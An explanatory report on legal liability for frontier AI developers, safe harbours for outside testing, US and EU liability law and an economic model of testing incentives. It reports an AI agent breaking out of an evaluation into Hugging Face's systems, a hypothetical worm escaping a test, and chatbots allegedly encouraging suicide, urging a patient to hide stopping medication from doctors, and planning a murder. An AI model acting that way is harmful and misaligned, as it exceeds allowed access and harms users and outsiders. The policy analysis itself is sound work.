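# Legal liability for frontier AI developers and safe harbours for taking part in testing

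## What liability, safe harbours and testing schemes are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. When one of those models harms someone, that person can sue the developer for compensation. Some developers, legislators and policy writers propose that developers who let outsiders test their models should face fewer lawsuits, or lawsuits that are harder to win. They hope this would lead to more testing, by people with less reason to be lenient than the developers themselves. Critics answer that fear of lawsuits is a large part of why companies test honestly. Two bills, California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 3444, contain versions of the proposal.

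A safe harbour is a rule that protects a party from some legal consequence if that party meets stated conditions. The protection can range from a complete bar on claims to a shift in the burden of proof, and the conditions can be demanding or very easy to meet. A proposal is therefore hard to judge without knowing which liability the developer would escape and what testing it would have to accept.

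The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration is a federal agency that advises the president on technology policy. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a longer report on AI accountability, the agency noted that only a small minority of commenters discussed safe harbours. Some of those doubted that AI companies should have one for the harm their systems cause. The Future Society, a think tank, warned in its comment of "liability-washing", meaning that companies commission outside audits to evade liability.

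### What the person suing has to prove

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. The most common kind is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The person suing must prove four things, each to the standard of "more likely than not":

- **Duty:** the developer owed this person reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
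- **Causation:** the lack of care led to the harm, and the harm was of a kind the developer could have foreseen.
- **Damage:** the person suffered a loss that the law compensates.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models (software that pursues a task on computers without step-by-step direction) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), this happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. If Hugging Face sued in negligence, it might prove causation easily, but it would also have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed care to a company outside the test and that a reasonable developer would have contained the agent better. Damage could be an obstacle too, since courts are often reluctant to compensate purely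 financial loss in negligence. Testing matters mostly to breach, because a court will ask which tests a careful developer would have run and what it would have done about the results.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care, so the claimant does not have to prove breach. Courts have traditionally kept this rule for activities such as blasting with explosives. If a legislature applied it to AI agents that break into other people's systems, Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI's agent broke in and what the break-in cost. OpenAI would have to pay however well it had tested the agent, but it would still have a reason to test, because fewer break-ins would reduce the damages it owed.

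Product liability makes a manufacturer legally responsible for harm caused by a defective product. The defect can be in how the product was made, in its design or in its warnings. If a chatbot kept a teenager talking about self-harm when a workable alternative design would have ended the conversation and pointed to help, the family's case would centre on the chatbot's design. The family would also need the court to accept that the chatbot is a product. In practice, design claims often depend on what a sensible manufacturer would have done instead, so they can closely resemble negligence claims.

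Under any of these rules, the injured person needs information that the developer usually holds. NTIA observed that people harmed by AI systems may never sue, because it can be hard to know or prove that an AI system was responsible. It thought audits and disclosures could help them trace the cause, and that more information about which processes are defensible could help companies in court. Outside testing can therefore strengthen either side's case, which is part of why developers ask for something in return for taking part.

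### Damages owed to victims and penalties owed to a regulator

The word "liability" also covers money that a company owes the government for breaking a rule. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Tort damages require a victim and grow with the victim's loss, but these penalties can apply when nobody has suffered a loss, and they do not compensate anyone who has.

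Proposals often relieve a developer of only one kind of liability. A bill can give tested developers a defence against victims' lawsuits but still let the attorney general seek penalties, or it can waive the penalties but still allow the lawsuits. The two kinds can also cover different incidents. The Kill Switch bill, unlike negligence law, excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and systems that a company does not offer to others. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it, though lawmakers introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

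### Who tests, who sees the result and who can stop a release

A developer can offer several kinds of testing as its side of the trade. They differ in how much control the developer keeps.

| Kind of testing | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the result | Can a failure stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | The developer | The developer, and the public as far as the developer publishes | Only if the developer decides so |
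| Hired outside evaluator | The developer | The developer, and others as far as the contract allows | Only if the developer decides so |
| Voluntary federal testing | Federal agencies do the testing | The agencies, and the developer as far as they share it | Not through the scheme |
| Audit under the White House Accord | The developer | A committee of the developer's board | Only if the company decides so |
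| Audit required by law | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Only if the statute gives a regulator or court that power |

Developers still do most testing themselves. They run evaluations, red-team their models and publish safety assessments, which can leave the maker of a model as its main assessor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Hiring an outside evaluator adds a new perspective, but the evaluator depends on the developer for its fee and for access to the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that government assessments could avoid this problem by using federally funded research centres that take no money from the developers whose models they assess.

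The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with developers. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements and renegotiated them. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and that developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could see what a model can do without them. CAISI has no permanent basis in statute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

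President Trump added a second federal channel on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies build a classified benchmark of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. It has no provision on lawsuits against developers.

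Officials finished the detailed framework in August and have kept it private. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting agreed to it, but that outsiders could not learn the thresholds or the list of trusted partners. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework excludes open models, that several agencies share the review, and that officials want to receive models as close to public release as possible. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake.

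When developers receive liability protection in return for testing, the scope of this testing matters as much as its secrecy. A benchmark of hacking ability would be of very little use to a court in the case of the chatbot and the teenager. If a safe harbour protected developers who took this test from every kind of claim, it would cover harms that nobody had tested for.

The government has other ways to stop a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published before officials finished the framework, notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model for review might reasonably wonder what the findings could lead to.

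**The White House Accord.** On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Trump called its standards "morally binding", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported, but they are voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers that each company promised:

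1. internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for unintended hacking;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
3. an independent external auditor who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, not whether the model is safe. A company with modest controls that work as designed could presumably pass. The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The signatories plan to meet and write standards together, which lawyers at Crowell & Moring think may raise antitrust concerns.

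Dates have been added to the Accord since October. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by 31 January as well.

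None of the Accord's four layers protects the companies from lawsuits, so developers have already promised some outside scrutiny without getting legal protection in return. The terms of that scrutiny also favour the companies, since the auditor reports to the company's own board. Anyone offering legal protection in exchange for testing should be able to say what the public would get beyond this.

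**Audits required by law.** State law is moving faster than federal law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's version, the RAISE Act, follows in January 2027. Illinois goes further and requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, a survey of the new rules by Tam, a Baker McKenzie lawyer. Annual audits are not timed to model releases, so they work better for checking a company's conduct than for deciding whether a new model can be released. The standard that companies are audited against also matters. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while public bodies verify the companies' claims about them, and counts New York's and Illinois's laws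 among those SB 53 inspired.

A statute can also limit the developer's choice of tester. Crowell & Moring report that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. A draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk of the listed kinds to it within 72 hours. But Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the department could block a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of very large harm.

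Congress had passed no such requirement by early December 2026, though several bills were pending, including the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes their plans for legislation on independent testing and company liability. A House Democrat had already proposed draft legislation in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

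### Safe harbours for outside researchers

In AI policy, "safe harbour" can also mean protection for independent researchers who test a company's model. They often do this without an invitation, for example by trying to get the model to produce dangerous instructions. This can violate the company's terms of service, and the company could sue them or close their accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that this threat deters good-faith safety research. They asked companies for a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue, and a technical one, meaning protection from account suspension.

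HackerOne, which connects organisations with security researchers, published a standard version of such a promise in January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action, and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. Third parties can still bring claims against the researcher, but the organisation commits to supporting the researcher if they do.

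This kind of safe harbour protects the tester from the developer. It does not take away any legal claim from people the model harms, and the researcher's findings may help them in court. NTIA also heard more support for it, with a number of commenters wanting protection for researchers and perhaps for some auditors.

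## What a frontier developer can be held liable for today

No US federal statute sets out when an AI developer must compensate the people its models harm, so liability depends mostly on state tort law, which judges have only recently started applying to language models. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024), a primer for readers without legal training, explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. AI developers have that duty even if no legislature writes a rule for them. Beyond this, the primer finds substantial uncertainty because each state has its own tort law and juries apply broad standards to particular facts.

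In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Product liability might apply too, but no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) and is helping to lead an American Law Institute project on AI liability, according to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The agreement among these three works is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Judges often consult the institute's work, so his views may influence the rulings he is trying to predict.

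### A user harmed by a chatbot

A user harmed by a chatbot can sue, and if the user has died, the family or estate can. In the best-known early case, Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She argued that the chatbot's design was defective, so the company should be liable however careful it had been. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company replied that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case.

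Lawyers disagree about what the court decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) reads the order as treating the app as a product if the alleged defect is in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions it contains. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the product question as still open. Even on the first reading, the order only let the claims proceed on the facts alleged, and one federal trial judge cannot settle the question for all fifty states. Garcia will not produce a fuller ruling, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it, along with four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

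The distinction between design and ideas matters because the First Amendment protects speech, but the two are hard to separate in a language model. A missing age check is plainly a design issue. A sentence that encourages a teenager to despair looks more like expression, but the developer's training choices may have made the model likely to produce it.

Courts have already considered liability for design features in social media cases. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed a young user regardless of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the judge rejected defences based on the First Amendment and on Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for content that other people post.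 Meta expects an appeals court to overturn the ruling. Section 230 probably gives AI developers less protection, since their own models write the text.

**Raine v. OpenAI and coordinated cases.** The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their seven claims combine product liability with negligence, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. They point out that ChatGPT already refused certain requests automatically, including some that would violate copyright, and that OpenAI could shut down conversations that crossed a danger threshold. This helps a design claim because it suggests a safer alternative was practical.

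A later lawsuit makes the same comparison in more detail. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medication and urged her to hide the plan from her doctors. Her parents' lawyers cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for how models should behave. The rulebook does not let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but it gives the guidance on medical advice lower authority. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

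If the lawyers have described the rulebook correctly, OpenAI knew how to impose a hard limit. The lawyers would still need to persuade a jury that a hard limit on medication advice was the better design. By OpenAI's count, more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, and some of them would lose useful answers under such a limit.

According to the RAND primer, courts give significant weight to industry custom in negligence cases, so a developer that skips safety tests its rivals run has a harder case to defend. But running the same tests as its rivals does not guarantee a win. In the 1932 T.J. Hooper case, about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

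Some families suing OpenAI argue negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a safety statute can count as a lack of reasonable care. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reports this argument in four of the eight cases described in the motion to coordinate them. All four rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The word "deliberately" could be a problem for the families, because it refers to a state of mind, and a chatbot's text is not obviously evidence of OpenAI's state of mind.

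Causation is contested too. Courts traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, not as something legally caused by a defendant's carelessness. They made exceptions where the defendant had a special duty to prevent the suicide or had caused the mental state that led to it. If the families can prove that ChatGPT reinforced despair or delusion, their claim fits the second exception.

Users who suffer only emotional harm may find it harder to recover damages, because negligence law recognises a duty to avoid causing such harm only in narrow circumstances. If a model foreseeably talked to a child in a sexualised way and caused severe distress, Ramakrishnan thinks the developer would owe the child nothing under existing negligence doctrine. He wants courts to widen the duty in such cases. He also wants them to let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot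 encouraging a minor's suicide, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

None of the coordinated cases against OpenAI has reached a verdict. A San Francisco judge brought them together at the end of January 2026, which put the pretrial work in one court but did not decide whether the claims have merit. Most accounts count 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco in October. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group behind many of the cases, expects the new ones to join the rest, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

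Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, and they also accuse it of moving from one release to the next with insufficient testing. A court could decide a deception claim without settling whether ChatGPT is a product, because the claim depends on what the company told the public. A developer can therefore also be held liable for its public statements about its testing.

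### A third party harmed by someone else's misuse

When someone uses a model to hurt another person, the victim can sue the developer even if the victim never used the model. A developer owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and product liability, where it applies, generally covers bystanders as well as buyers. These claims are harder to win, however, because someone other than the developer committed the crime.

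Courts used to readily find that a criminal's choice ended the responsibility of anyone who had carelessly made the crime easier. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern trend in which misuse breaks the chain of causation only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Developers publish warnings about misuse and build safeguards against it, so they will struggle to claim that they could not have foreseen it, although the safeguards also help them show reasonable care. However, the RAND primer warns that foreseeability is a pliable concept. Some courts require the misuse to be especially foreseeable, and some refuse to hold defendants, such as gun manufacturers, liable even when it was.

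The victim must also show that the model made a difference. In one of Lawfare's hypothetical cases, a company releases a model without carefully evaluating it for misuse, and a criminal uses it to build a destructive computer worm. The company is plausibly liable because the criminal could not have built the worm without the model, and reasonable safeguards would have prevented the criminal from building it with the model. If the criminal could have got the same help from a search engine, the claim would be much weaker.

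Reasonable care here overlaps heavily with testing. The RAND primer's suggestions include evaluating models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring use of hosted models and securing the model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model) against theft. It also advises developers to release models in ways that make others less likely to strip out the safeguards. A developer that publishes its weights can no longer monitor or withdraw the model, so testing before release matters more.

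The clearest test of these rules so far concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Survivors and victims' families sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, and one plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI says it could not have known about the plan and had no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and by 25 November OpenAI had again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

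Much depends on how specifically the court describes the risk. OpenAI probably could not have foreseen this particular shooting, but it could certainly have foreseen that some user would consult ChatGPT while planning violence. If foreseeing that general risk is enough, the case moves on to whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, which a jury would normally decide. If the court requires that the particular shooting was foreseeable, developers would rarely be liable for misuse unless they knew something about the individual user.

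A federal court in California is hearing a separate group of suits, over a mass shooting in Canada, that raise roughly the same issue. Since Tarasoff in 1976, California has required psychotherapists to take reasonable steps to protect people their patients seriously threaten. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejects the comparison. Its argument has some merit, because a therapist treats a limited number of patients and exercises professional judgement about each. The argument would be less persuasive if OpenAI's monitoring had already identified the user as dangerous.

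Other suits involve both misuse and harm to the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his paranoid beliefs. Both estates have sued OpenAI, claiming defective design and failure to warn. In April 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the federal case for a similar one in state court, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reports. His ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

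Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a personalised plan for murdering her husband. If the plaintiffs prove this, OpenAI could hardly argue that ChatGPT only gave her factual information that anyone could look up.

A victim can sometimes get a court order before the court considers damages. In April 2026 a woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her got a San Francisco judge to order OpenAI to keep his account locked. The temporary order ran until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

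### A company whose systems a model enters during a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the platform Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed test incidents in 2026. When an incident like this harms an outside company, that company can sue. Its case is simpler than the shooting victims' cases in one respect, because the developer or its contractor was running the test and no criminal came between the developer and the harm.

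Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a similar case two years earlier. In it, researchers test a model's abilities by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages property around the world. They thought the developer might well be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. A court would ask how well the developer had isolated the test from real systems, whether anyone was monitoring it, and how quickly they could stop it. Since July, a developer would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent leaving its test.

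The biggest obstacle to a claim may be that courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss. A hacked company typically pays for investigation and repairs and loses business, all of which may count as purely financial loss if nothing physical is damaged. The company could argue that altered files or disabled servers are damaged property, but courts disagree on how to treat data.

Ramakrishnan would close this gap by requiring developers to take care that their agents do not do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them, such as breaking into someone's servers. This is a proposal for future courts, so Hugging Face could not rely on it today. Federal anti-hacking law allows some victims to sue, but its main provisions target people who intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI intended its models to attempt hacking inside an evaluation, which is different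 from intending them to access Hugging Face's systems.

Product liability probably would not help either. It usually applies only when someone has sold or distributed the product, and Ramakrishnan points out that it does not cover models used only inside a company, even if courts decide that models are products.

The argument for strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is slightly better. Courts typically refuse to apply it to an object that has left the defendant's control, but a developer still controls a model under test. However, courts are reluctant to add new activities to the list, and one factor they consider is whether reasonable care could reduce the danger. Better isolation presumably could have reduced it here, which is a reason to apply negligence instead.

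When a developer hires an outside evaluator to run a test, each party is normally liable for its own negligence. The developer might be at fault for handing over a model with its safeguards removed without explaining what it could do, or for choosing an evaluator who lacked the necessary skill. The evaluator might be at fault for connecting the test to the open internet or failing to monitor it. A company that hires an independent contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's negligence, but courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work, and testing a model's hacking ability could qualify. The contract can settle which party ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the rights of a victim who never signed it. A victim would probably sue both, particularly if the evaluator was too small to pay.

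Some litigation over OpenAI's incident has begun, but Hugging Face, whose systems the agents entered, has not sued. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight attorneys general cite the incident in their complaints, and that Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The five private complaints filed that week came from users, their families and a proposed class of children. Iowa's count may therefore give a court its first chance to consider how carefully a developer must run such a test, but a ruling for the state would not necessarily compensate Hugging Face.

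### California's AB 316 and the Future of Life Institute's model bill

In all three cases, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Because the law covers users as well as developers, it would also apply to a hired evaluator.

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another person shares the blame. In the Hugging Face example, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents decided on their own to leave the test, but it could still argue that it had isolated them as carefully as any reasonable developer would.

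The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wants states to go considerably further. In July 2026 it published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures to adopt or adapt. The bill would settle the argument in Garcia by declaring frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. It also could not avoid liability by showing that a customer had fine-tuned the model, unless it proved the changes were substantial, not reasonably foreseeable, and the cause of the harm.

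The bill would make testing before release part of the legal test for a defect. A court would have to consider whether the developer's testing was reasonable in "scope, rigor, and independence", including whether:

- the developer had looked for capabilities that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption;
- the people attacking the model had enough independence, expertise, time and access to find its foreseeable failures;
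- the developer had tested its controls in realistic conditions, beyond the laboratory;
- it had kept records of the results and of any decision to release despite known risks;
- it had tested again after significantly changing the model.

Under this bill, good outside testing would help a developer in court but would not protect it from being sued. Meeting a regulation or a voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim, and following the state of the art might not be enough either. A developer would have to keep its test records for at least six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against it.

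Read literally, the bill could make an outside evaluator liable if a test causes harm. It defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates a frontier model, even for their own purposes, and makes deployers jointly liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause. "Jointly" here means that the victim could collect the full amount from either the developer or the evaluator, and whichever paid would then have to recover a share from the other. A small testing organisation might reasonably hesitate to accept the work, which would conflict with the bill's support for independent testing.

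### The European Union's new Product Liability Directive

American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but EU Directive 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive. Liability does not depend on fault, but the injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

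The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a user could claim if a chatbot seriously damaged their mental health. A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to a victim merely because a third party's act contributed to the harm. This should help people injured through someone else's misuse of a product, though they must still prove a defect. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

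One uncertainty remains for chatbots, because the directive's recitals state that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied a similar idea under the old directive, ruling that a newspaper was not a defective product just because one of its columns gave wrong and harmful health advice. A developer could compare its chatbot's answers to that column. The claimant would reply that the defect lies in the system that produced the answers, much as the plaintiffs argued in Garcia.

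The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that the secrecy around AI developers' testing makes it hard to establish liability, and the disclosure rule addresses that directly. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

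- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the unproven element is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

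A manufacturer has several defences. It can show that it never placed the product on the market, or that the defect probably did not exist when the product entered the market. The second defence is weaker for software, because a manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A manufacturer can also show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A developer cannot rely on it simply because it chose not to look for defects.

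Passing a safety test is not one of the listed defences. Complying with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, for example if a regulation forced a manufacturer to build something dangerous.

A company in Hugging Face's position could not recover anything under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. A developer could also point out that it had not yet placed the model on the market.

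The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped such a company with a claim based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each EU country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault.

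The Product Liability Directive also needs national legislation, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's government, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace its existing product liability act. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private developer. So for a while, a European user's protection under the new rules may depend on where they live.

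## How the prospect of damages changes spending on testing

A developer decides how much to test a model long before any court rules on harm the model causes. The decision depends on the damages the developer expects to pay, so economists who study tort law start from expected damages.

In the standard economic model of liability, a developer spends an amount *x* on care, such as testing a model and fixing what the tests find. The chance of harm is *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and *D* is the damages the developer expects to pay if harm occurs. The developer chooses the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*D*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*, where *H* is the whole harm, including any part the developer never pays for. At that level, spending one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. If *D* is smaller than *H*, the developer spends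 less on care than is best for society.

Strict liability makes *D* equal to *H*, since taking care is no defence. Under negligence, *D* equals *H* for a developer that took less care than the court requires, and zero for one that took enough. If the court requires the level of care that is best for society, the developer's cheapest option is to meet that requirement exactly. In theory, then, both rules lead to the same amount of testing.

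Under negligence, a court has to work out how much testing was worthwhile, whereas under strict liability it only has to measure the harm. A careful developer also pays nothing under negligence for harm that happens despite its care, so it can ignore that harm when it decides how many models to release. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997) adds that when companies pay for all the harm they do, their prices reflect it and customers buy less of a dangerous product.

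Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives another reason to prefer strict liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argues that negligence liability only pushes developers to adopt well-established precautions. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its models cause, so it also gains from inventing better tests.

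### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a new model has a 20% chance of containing a dangerous flaw. If nobody fixes the flaw, it has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, so releasing the model untested creates expected harm of 0.2 × 0.1 × $500 million, or $10 million.

A test costs $2 million and always finds the flaw if there is one. A fix costs $30 million and removes the flaw. The developer needs the fix one time in five, so testing, and fixing when needed, costs an average of $2 million + 0.2 × $30 million, or $8 million. That is less than $10 million, so the test is worth running.

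Suppose a developer can prevent $10 million of harm by spending $2 million on a test and $6 million on a fix. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for all the harm will do both. Negligence gives the same result if the court does the arithmetic correctly, because a reasonable developer would spend $8 million to prevent $10 million of harm. If the test cost $5 million, the total would be $11 million, and neither rule should make the developer run it. Victims could then recover their losses under strict liability but not under negligence.

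If victims win only 30% of the time, perhaps because they struggle to prove what caused their injuries, releasing the model untested costs the developer $3 million on average, so it does not test. Testing would pay for itself only if victims won at least 80% of the time. A developer that always loses in court but can pay only $350 million faces an expected cost of $7 million, so it does not test either.

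| Developer | Expected cost of not testing | Expected cost of testing and fixing | Does it test? | Would it fix a flaw that someone else found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | $10m | $8m | Yes | Yes: ignoring it costs $50m, fixing it $30m |
| Loses 30% of cases | $3m | $8m | No | No: ignoring it costs $15m, fixing it $30m |
| Can pay only $350m | $7m | $8m | No | Yes: ignoring it costs $35m, fixing it $30m |

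The last column shows what a free outside test would achieve. The developer with $350 million will not pay $2 million to look for a flaw that is probably absent, but it would fix any flaw that a government office found for free. The developer that usually wins in court would ignore the result. This assumes that the result would not improve the victims' chances, though in practice it might.

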